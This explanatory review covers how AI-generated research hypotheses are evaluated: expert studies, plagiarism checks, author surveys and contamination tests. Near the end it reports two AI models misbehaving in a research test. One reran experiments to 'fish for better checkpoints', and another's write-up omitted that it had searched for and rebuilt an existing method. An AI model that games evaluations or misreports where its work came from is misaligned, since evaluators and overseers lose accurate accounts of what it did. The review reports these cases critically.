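José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs make their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into new cells. Researchers did not know how cf-PICIs reach so many different species. A 2025 paper by He, Patkowski and colleagues reports that they use tails from phages of unrelated species.

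The Imperial team had this result but had not published it when they put the question to Co-Scientist in 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, matched the team's finding. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* stressed that the hypothesis had not appeared anywhere and that nobody in the team had shared it.

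*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system's main paper in *Nature*, says that Co-Scientist had "only minimal background information". But *New Scientist* reported in *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* that the material included the team's own 2023 paper, which described how cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread. Both accounts can be true if the background was short but included that paper. Co-Scientist can also search the internet, so it might have found the paper anyway.

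The system therefore had the information that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and the question included the fact that they cross between species. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails come from phages of other species too. This was correct and useful, but a much smaller step than "solving in two days what took scientists ten years" implies. Penadés told *New Scientist*, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." Scientists also spent most of the ten years on experiments, which Co-Scientist didn't do.

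People who already knew the answer also chose the question. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says that the team designed the question around their recent unpublished experiments. Penadés and a colleague, Tiago Costa, also co-wrote Google's first report on the system, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025). In the system's favour, it ranked the right explanation first without access to the answer, which MOOSE-Chem could rarely do. But a random ordering of five explanations would put the right one first one time in five, and this is a single case.

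The researchers had missed the step because in 2023 they believed that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. *New Scientist* suggested that Co-Scientist may have found the right answer because it overlooked this supposed limit.

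## What experts and authors say about generated ideas

People who work in a field can judge a generated idea without comparing it with a published one, but their verdict depends on what they know and what the study's researchers ask them.

### Over 100 researchers as writers and reviewers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 language-processing researchers $300 each to write a research idea, and paid 79 to review ideas without knowing where they came from. Of the 104 participants, 24 did both. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as coding, safety and factual accuracy. Each writer chose a topic, and the team matched the writer's idea with a generated one on the same topic.

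For each topic, the program retrieved up to 120 papers and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 4,000 short ideas, with ten of the most relevant papers in each prompt. The program then removed near-duplicates, had the model expand the rest into full proposals, and ranked them by pairwise comparison. The reviewers saw 49 of the top-ranked proposals and 49 that Si had picked by hand; 17 proposals were in both sets.

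All the proposals followed the same template, and a model rewrote them in one style to hide their source. In a small check, experts could tell human from generated proposals only half the time, no better than guessing. The generated proposals were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words against 900 for the human ones.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas | Generated, ranked by the model | Generated, picked by Si |
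| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The generated ideas led on novelty by 0.80 or 0.97 points, a moderate effect of about half the standard deviation of the individual reviews. Si and colleagues compared the scores in three ways: treating each review as a separate data point, averaging the reviews of each idea, and comparing the scores that the same reviewer gave to both kinds of idea. In all three tests, the lead on novelty was statistically significant but the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not. Only the generated ideas that Si selected scored significantly higher overall, and only in two of the three tests.

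The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared fairly ordinary human ideas with the best selected from thousands of generated ones. Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked whether both halves put the same ideas near the top and bottom. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66% and 72% for reviews of full papers at two AI conferences.

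### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the generated ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose a topic but received an idea at random, without learning its source. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which other researchers reviewed blind.

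| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Generated ideas, before | Generated ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The generated ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences were not significant. The follow-up therefore shows that the generated ideas no longer scored higher, but not that they were worse.

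Luck may have exaggerated the fall. The 24 generated ideas started with higher scores than the full sets from the first study (6.00 for expected effectiveness, against 5.48 and 5.57), and the 19 human ideas started slightly lower than the full human set (4.83 against 5.10). Scores that are high or low by chance tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement. But this would explain less than half of the difference in how far the two groups' effectiveness scores fell.

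The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work. One wrote of a generated idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." The later reviewers could see the results. One pointed out that a generated method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Cost also had a small effect, because six of the generated ideas called for human raters and the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

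The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain because the methods had not changed. An impressive name or an ambitious plan may have raised the original scores.

In most cases, an idea's score before it was carried out correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. For generated ideas, the correlation between excitement scores before and after was moderately negative. This is a problem for contests such as Idea Arena and HypoArena, whose judges see no results.

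### Looking for the source

Reviewers may also overrate an idea's novelty because they don't know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that 50 generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the originals. Four of the documents were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were sample papers from the AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi produced the other 36 with a slightly cheaper version of Si's program, on topics the experts knew well.

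| Score | Similarity to earlier work | Documents | Confirmed by the source's authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | The method corresponds one-to-one with that of one or two earlier papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mixture of two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | – |
| 2 | Very slight similarity | 14 | – |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | – |

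Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. When an expert gave either score, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the suspected source's authors and adjusted the score based on the reply. The source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents, or 24%. Including another six whose source authors could not be reached raises the total to 36%.

The published counts also imply that the authors' replies lowered the scores of six other documents to 2 or 3, so a third of the checked accusations failed. If the unchecked ones failed at the same rate, the true figure would be about 32%.

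One of the documents with a 5 was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example from Si's study. It proposes a way to estimate how confident a language model should be in its answer. The experts traced it to a 2023 paper, *Generating with Confidence*, whose authors agreed that the methods matched. The generated version used different names for the parts. A "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected, became a "resonance graph". Si's reviewers had given this proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the average for human ideas.

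### Why the automatic checks missed it

Si's program checks its own proposals for copied ideas. A model writes search queries, collects up to 100 papers from Semantic Scholar and compares the proposal with the ten most relevant. The check removed only about 1% of the proposals, and the documents that later scored a 5 had passed it.

To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and then tested whether models could detect the copying.

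| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copy and the original side by side | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The copy and a search engine | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The copy and its own memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |

Both models usually recognised the copying once they had the right paper, so the main difficulty was finding it. OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, missed all 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi tested. When a proposal renames everything, a search engine has few terms to match. The novelty checks in SciMON and Chain of Ideas probably share this weakness.

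### A match can be a success or a theft

A generated method that corresponds point by point to an existing paper would get the top Matched Score in a rediscovery test, but in Gupta and Pruthi's study it gets the top score for plagiarism. The difference depends on whether the model could have read the paper. Rediscovery tests use papers from after the model's knowledge cutoff, whereas Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to consider only papers available by April 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended. A rediscovery test may give high scores to what Gupta and Pruthi would call copying if its cutoff is wrong or if the idea was circulating before the paper appeared.

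Calling the overlap "plagiarism" also overstates the evidence. The experts could not tell whether the model had reproduced a paper from its training data, taken the idea from its search results or arrived at the same method independently. The origin hardly matters to a scientist who wants a new project, because someone has already done the work. A system that is good at rediscovery will sometimes propose projects that aren't new, so its users need a reliable way to find earlier work.

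Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it, and that the sample may be skewed because each expert chose three proposals out of five. They also think the true plagiarism rate could be higher than 24%, because the experts had limited time to search.

A more serious gap is that nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way, so the 24% can't show that models copy more than researchers do. People also reuse methods, sometimes without knowing it, and reviewers in Si's study described several human ideas as small changes to existing techniques. The 24% is still evidence that reviewers can give high novelty ratings to ideas that aren't new.

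### Asking authors about their own papers

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from the problems in the scientists' own papers. They chose these scientists because they know the problems better than most reviewers do.

The team started with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, 68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They left out arXiv, the largest source of preprints in computing and mathematics, partly because models often train on its full texts. For each paper, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses, some factual context and the central puzzle. The team discarded any context or puzzle with a sentence too similar to the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models, the newest from 2025, each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors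 had.

One chemistry example concerns perovskite solar cells, whose light-absorbing film forms from a solution containing a lead salt. The question was how the ion paired with lead affects the film. The original hypothesis was that acetate gives larger crystal grains because its by-product escapes slowly and delays the start of crystallisation. GPT-4.1 proposed that chloride slows crystallisation and gives a more uniform film. In a rediscovery test, a scorer would have to decide whether a similar mechanism with a different ion counts as a match.

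Bao and colleagues asked the authors for their opinions instead, sending each one five hypotheses chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and how likely it was to be true, and also rated their willingness to pursue it. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The response rate was about 6%, though those who replied were similar to the rest in age, publications, citations and past work with AI.

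The scientists knew that a model had written the hypotheses, and they did not rate any human ones. The survey therefore can't show whether they would have preferred a colleague's ideas.

### How varied the ideas are

Generating more ideas helps little if most of them are repeats. In Si's first study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Gupta and Pruthi got 138 distinct ideas from 500 attempts with the same method, which suggests that going from 500 to 4,000 attempts added only about 60. The exact numbers depend on what the researchers count as a repeat. MOOSE-Chem's hypotheses may well overlap in the same way.

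The surviving ideas were also fairly alike. Gupta and Pruthi compared embeddings of the titles of generated proposals and human papers on the same topics. The generated titles were about three-quarters as spread out as the human ones, and a simple program could tell the two apart 94% of the time. Titles are only a rough guide to ideas, and style may explain part of the difference.

The survey of preprint authors had more favourable results for newer models. It covered 19 models that answered directly and seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Bao and colleagues calculated the difference between each hypothesis's embedding and the puzzle's, then measured how widely these differences varied. By one measure, the spread was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the others. Different direct-answer models also tended to give similar hypotheses for the same paper.

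Reasoning models did not differ significantly from the human authors in variety. At least for these models, the result doesn't support the claim about diverging in the paper's earlier title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. However, the measure loses a lot of detail by reducing each hypothesis to two or three numbers. Each model also answered only once per paper, so the result doesn't show that a reasoning model could write 4,000 ideas on one topic without repeating itself.

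Using models from several companies may not add much variety either. Hypotheses from different companies' models were at least as similar to each other as those from the same company's models.

### Few models predict that nothing will happen

The "no" in the survey's title refers partly to null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues counted only cases where researchers predicted no effect, not the routine "no difference" hypothesis that a statistical test tries to reject. In one social science paper, researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change their feelings about the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would make people warmer toward that party, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people were.

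Human authors proposed such a null in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. The gap is consistent, but it would hardly show up in a rediscovery test because so few target papers predict a null.

Bao and colleagues suggest that models learned this tendency from a literature in which null results rarely appear. Training models to please users could also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. Two small models proposed far fewer nulls after this training than before it, and a third proposed slightly more. The prompt's request for "publishable" hypotheses may also have contributed, because null results are hard to publish.

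The authors also had an advantage, because they could draw on experience and preliminary results that no model had seen.

Systems that searched the web while they worked still rarely proposed a null, although a search could in principle show them which effects scientists expect. Giving models a paper's introduction, with or without its related-work section, instead of the short context also made no consistent difference to the number of nulls, and the hypotheses themselves hardly changed. This suggests that the short context already contained most of what the models would use, but it doesn't rule out gains from searching outside the field, as MOOSE-Chem does.

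### Scientists prefer ideas like their own

Authors were more willing to pursue a generated hypothesis if it resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical. A hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to the author's own scored about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. The author's willingness to pursue it was also 0.13 points higher than these ratings alone would predict.

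Bao and colleagues see this as a bias towards the familiar. Some of it may be sound judgement, because authors had often tested their own hypothesis and knew the result. Either way, an author would probably give a low novelty rating to a generated hypothesis that exactly matched their own, although it would be a perfect answer in a rediscovery test.

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis rose by 0.31 points for each extra point they gave it for probability, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, even though they did not rate them significantly lower.

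Chemists rated the generated hypotheses slightly higher than social scientists did on all three scales. After adjusting for the ratings and other factors, chemists were also 0.16 points more willing than social scientists to pursue the hypotheses. The difference from social scientists was 0.23 points for medicine and 0.12 for biology. Few of the papers were in chemistry, so the results for that field are less certain than those for biology.

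### LLM judges and the scientists

The survey also tested LLM judges on a large scale. Such judges' ratings had already agreed only loosely with those of chemists in MOOSE-Chem and AI researchers in Idea Arena. Bao and colleagues gave three judges the same instructions as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale, so they explained at most about an eighth of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The best of the three judges could search the web. The judges scored nearly every idea a little above the middle of the scale, including weak ideas that the scientists scored low. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped.

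Judges did somewhat better when choosing between two hypotheses. They agreed with the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, depending on the judge and the criterion, compared with 50% for guessing. But their choices shifted when the team changed the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

LLM judges also rated generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so we can't tell from the survey which were more novel. Still, the result is a reason for caution about HypoArena's rankings.

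Training on the scientists' preferences improved the predictions. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On new chemistry pairs, it picked the scientist's choice 63% of the time for novelty, 59% for feasibility and 68% for probability. A version trained only on chemistry did worse on all three, probably because it had too few examples.

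For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time, though the comparison isn't exact because they were judging full papers. The trained model also had the scientist's own hypothesis in its prompt. Scientists tend to rate ideas similar to their own as more probable and less novel, so the model may have done well partly by measuring how closely ideas resembled that hypothesis.

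## Keeping the answer out of the model: dates, disguised problems and unlearning

A high score on a rediscovery test means little if the model learned the answer in training. To prevent this, most researchers choose target papers newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, as Yang and colleagues did for MOOSE-Chem. But an idea often becomes public before its paper comes out, and a model's training may continue past its official cutoff.

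### How an answer gets past a cutoff

Journals usually publish a paper months after the researchers submit it. By then the researchers may have posted a preprint, given a talk with an online abstract or put the result in a student's thesis. Chemists with a commercially useful reaction often file for a patent before they publish, because in many countries publishing first can prevent them from getting one. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a paper that takes longer than that will appear after the patent application.

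Earlier papers by the same group can contain most of an idea too. Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails was a short step from a paper the Imperial team had published in 2023. Checking the target paper's date doesn't reveal this overlap, and it isn't obvious that a test should rule out such earlier papers, since human researchers build on them too.

Cutoff dates are also vague. Companies usually give only a month, if anything, and they rarely list their training data. The date normally refers to the main stage of training, but companies then train their models on smaller collections of text that may be newer. They can also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

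A test may be contaminated for a newer model even if it was clean for an older one. Choi (2026), in *ShadowMiner v1*, decided not to use a public benchmark for this reason. The benchmark's target papers were newer than GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff, but the model Choi wanted to test came out in December 2025 and could have learned from all of them.

A model with a search tool can look the answer up, as Chain of Ideas apparently did when it found the AbGen paper. The obvious remedy is to cut off internet access, as the AI company Prime Intellect did with its research agents, which are models that write code and run experiments on their own. In earlier runs the agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused on code changes that other people had already proposed. The offline runs didn't produce a fundamentally new method either, and the winning techniques all resembled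 published ones. The agents could have learned about those in training, which blocking the internet doesn't affect.

### The same answer in different words

Training data can also contain an answer in a form that a search for the original wording would miss. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test questions, meaning training examples that teach a model enough to solve the question even though the text is different. For example, one question asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. A program in the training data does this by calling itself on each inner list, while the test's own solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, so the two share very little text.

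Spiesberger and colleagues compared embeddings of the test questions with embeddings of all the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the main training text. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Together, the filters that AI companies use to clean their data removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

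To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then trained copies of the models on the same set, but with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. This gave each question four duplicates, the rate they estimated for real training data. By the end of training, the models trained with duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than the models trained without them. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 MuSR questions that had no duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this second gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. In a separate experiment, training on text that was close to the questions in embedding but did not duplicate them barely changed the MuSR score.

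None of these tests involved scientific hypotheses, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. But a model could easily learn a target paper's idea from a review article or a competing group's paper that describes it in other words. The gain on questions without duplicates is harder to apply to hypotheses. A model that has read thousands of machine learning papers may learn what kinds of solutions they tend to propose, which would raise its match rate on papers it has never seen. That could count as contamination or as expertise, since PhD students learn their field in much the same way.

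### Older papers against newer ones

If a model remembers the answers, it should do better on papers from before its cutoff than on equally difficult papers from after it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, made this comparison with agents that have to re-establish a finding by experiment. (This is a different group from the one behind SciMON.)

FIRE-Bench centers on 30 studies of language model behavior from leading machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. The agent gets the research question, datasets and evaluation criteria, but not the original experimental design or conclusion. It has to plan an experiment, write and run the code, and state what it found. A language model then splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and compares them. The result is an F1 score, as in ProjectionBench, but on a scale from 0 to 100.

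One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document is in a long prompt. The published study found a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the document is near the start or the end. The best agent scored 91.7. Agents did much worse when the study depended on a careful control. In a study of racial bias in medicine, the researchers had removed every sign of race from patients' notes, added back a single label and compared the model's predictions. All four agents skipped the removal step, and two of them scored 0.

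Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4, had the highest average at 46.7. Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9, and OpenHands, an open-source system, averaged 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. The scores varied a lot between runs of the same task. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so they don't show what current agents can do.

For the contamination check, Wang and colleagues rated each task as easy, medium or hard without looking at the scores. The rating depended on how many steps the experiment needed, how carefully it had to control for other explanations, and how complex the analysis was. The table shows the average F1 scores for OpenHands, with the number of papers in brackets.

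| Model and difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Older papers score higher in three rows and newer papers in the other three, so papers the model could have read show no clear advantage. Without matching for difficulty, GPT-5 would average about 44 on the older papers and 30 on the newer ones, but only one of its 12 newer papers was easy. With the same mix of difficulty as the newer papers, the older ones would average about 37. With so few papers, the remaining seven-point gap could easily be chance, but the comparison could also miss a real effect of that size.

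Wang and colleagues caution that cutoff dates are approximate, that nobody outside the companies knows what is in the training data, and that the groups are small. They conclude only that there is no sign of strong contamination.

They also argue that the task offers some protection, because even an agent that has read the paper must still write working code and draw a conclusion from the output. This protection is limited, because the score depends only on the final conclusion, and an agent that remembered the published finding could report it whatever its own experiment showed. Wang and colleagues also did not block the agents from looking for the original papers online, but they inspected the agents' logs and found that the agents had followed the instructions to explore for themselves.

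### A freeze date

Choi's system, ShadowMiner, extracts facts from AI papers and looks for gaps, such as a method that nobody has tested on a dataset used for similar methods. It adapts one of its search patterns from Swanson's. A language model, GLM-4.7, then writes hypotheses to fill the gaps.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025. Choi relied on this date rather than the model's exact training cutoff, since a model can't have been trained on papers that appeared after its release. ShadowMiner used only literature up to a "freeze date" of 1 January 2026 and wrote 103 hypotheses on nine AI topics. Choi then used OpenAI's o3 to check each hypothesis against up to five later papers, counting a match if any of them took the same core approach to the same problem. By this standard, 40 of the 103 hypotheses (39%) matched later research.

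But 13 of the 40 matched papers came from databases that record when a journal or conference published a paper, which can be well after it first appeared online. The other 27 came from arXiv, which records when a paper was first posted there. Counting only the arXiv matches lowers the rate to 26%. Choi treats this as a lower bound, because some of the other 13 hypotheses might also match a paper on arXiv.

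In a second run, Choi moved the freeze date back to June 2024, which meant GLM-4.7 could have seen some of the "future" papers in training. This time 44 of 87 hypotheses (51%) had a match. Memory may have helped, but the earlier date also allowed about 27 months for a match instead of about eight, so Choi draws no conclusion from the difference.

A freeze date also can't exclude an idea that was already published. A panel of judge models labelled 21 of the hypotheses from the main run as already covered by existing papers. Of these, 12 matched a later paper, as did 24 of the 71 labelled as new. If the labels are right, a third of the 36 matches were for ideas published before the freeze date.

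The matches also depend on o3's judgment, because no human has checked them. When Choi had o3 compare the hypotheses with papers on unrelated topics, it found only one match in 103, so it doesn't accept every pairing. But unrelated papers are easy to reject, so this test is weaker evidence of how o3 judges a hypothesis that is close to a paper's but not the same.

Testing agents on unpublished research keeps the answer out of the model more reliably than any cutoff date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. On two such papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The agents may still have learned from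 the authors' earlier papers. Each question is also usable only until its paper is published, so it is hard to build a large benchmark this way.

### Rewriting the problem

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, as problems without solutions. They told it to describe each problem faithfully but more abstractly, and to avoid hints about the answer. The rewritten problems keep the technical vocabulary, so a model trained on a paper might still recognise its problem.

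Three open models then proposed solutions without any search tool, revising them in response to criticism from a second model. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three, also judged the solutions. It considered them feasible and likely to work for more than 70% of the problems, but they strictly matched the published solution less than 19% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the models were solving the problems, not recalling solutions. The low match rate does suggest that the models were rarely reciting the target papers. However, a model could remember another published method that fits the problem, which would count as a success but not as a rediscovery. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found generated proposals that presented old methods under new names. The failures also fit this explanation, because the models did well with familiar methods and badly when the solution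 required an analogy from another field.

The team also tried to keep the target papers out of the training data by choosing models with cutoffs before the ICLR 2025 submission deadline. This excludes the submissions but not earlier preprints. As a further check, 20 AI researchers compared generated and published solutions to problems from ICLR 2026, without knowing which was which. They judged the generated solution better at solving the problem in 73.5% of comparisons, excluding ties. But they were judging written proposals, and the follow-up study by Si and colleagues showed how much such judgments can change once someone carries out the idea.

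### Hiding the names

Dates can't help with famous discoveries, because every large model has read about them. A tester could instead try to disguise the discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how difficult this is. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter open model five cases, each with two rival explanations, and asked which one was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. Three cases came from history, and the researchers made up the other two as controls. In one historical case, the explanations were dark energy, which would speed up the expansion of the universe, and a grey dust that would make distant exploding stars look fainter.

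The model saw each case 12 times in each of three versions. The first used the real names. The second replaced every name with an arbitrary one but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The third also left out the statistics. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Case | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
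| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| The two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity remained recognizable in the disguised problem because of its algebra. The theory contains the expression 1/√(1 − v²), where v is an object's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This expression describes, for example, how much a moving clock slows down. Calling the speed q instead of v does not change the expression's form, which appears in textbooks on the subject.

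The researchers conclude that, on these five cases, the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. That may be true of the historical cases, but memory doesn't easily explain the results on the made-up ones. The model can't have read a history of something the researchers invented, yet hiding the names lowered its accuracy there from 83% to 25%, a bigger drop than in any of the historical cases. Hiding a name also removes information about the thing it refers to. A model can use the fact that dust absorbs light when it reads "dust", but not when it reads "entity B". So accuracy may have fallen because the model could no longer recall the answer or because it could no longer understand the question, and the experiment doesn't show which. It also covers only one fairly small model and five cases.

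This would be a serious problem in chemistry. If a tester replaced "ruthenium" with an invented name, the model could no longer recognise the Wuhan electrode, but it also could not know that the metal is good at adding hydrogen to aromatic rings. Describing the metal's properties would restore that knowledge but might reveal its identity.

### Deleting the answer

The most direct approach would be to remove the answer from the model itself. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer has a particular piece of knowledge. Researchers developed it mainly to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Robert Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using it to test for discovery. (Robert Yang is an independent researcher, not the Yang of MOOSE-Chem.) The test would go like this:

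1. Choose a known result, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. List everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting results and chains of reasoning from which a model could piece it together. Yang calls this the result's "forget-closure".
3. Alter the model to remove the whole list.
4. Check that the knowledge is really gone and that the model still works normally on unrelated tasks.
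5. Give the model only basic principles and tools, and ask it to derive the result again. A program checks the answer.

One of Yang's two examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. After a mismatch, it uses what it has already read to avoid going back over the same letters. Unlearning would remove the algorithm from the model, along with every explanation and code template for it, and the model would then try to invent an efficient search method. Hidden test cases would check whether the new program was correct and fast enough. The other example is a mathematical theorem, where a proof checker such as Lean would verify the new proof.

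Yang outlines these two pilots but has not run them, and the paper reports no other experiments. It describes three problems with current unlearning methods. Knowledge is entangled, so a model can often reconstruct a deleted fact from related ones. Many methods only suppress a fact, and the right prompt can bring it back. Even when a fact seems to be gone, a little further training may restore it.

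Better methods could reduce all three problems, but it would still be hard to decide what belongs on the list. A list of everything that leads to a theorem would include the axioms, which the model needs for the new derivation. The list therefore has to stop somewhere, and the difficulty of the test depends on where. For the deuterium reaction, the list might include earlier work on ruthenium catalysts and heavy water, which are the inspirations the model is supposed to find in a rediscovery test. The task would be close to impossible if this work were deleted, but keeping it would leave much of the answer in the model.

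Yang thinks success would be evidence that a model can construct knowledge, and failure would be evidence of a limit. Success would be good evidence if the checks in step 4 were reliable. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the unlearning might have damaged the model's reasoning in that area, and good scores on unrelated tasks wouldn't rule this out. Unlearning also requires access to the model's parameters, so only the companies that own the leading closed models could run this test on them.

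### A training method the models had not seen

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports a test by the research group Epoch AI based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, too late for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to have learned about it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, a sandbox without internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Each model had to invent, test and improve a new technique. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that this technique achieved, so the model didn't need to arrive at SDPO itself.

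Sol reached 15%, while Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) write that a generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but that its technique made training much slower. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Both models reran almost identical experiments, hoping for a lucky result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

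By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up in October, newer models were available that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of having memorised its details, so the test had stayed uncontaminated for well under a year. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its own write-up did not mention SDPO, and someone who read only that could have mistaken the result for an independent discovery. The record of its work shows that it had searched the starting code for "SDPO".

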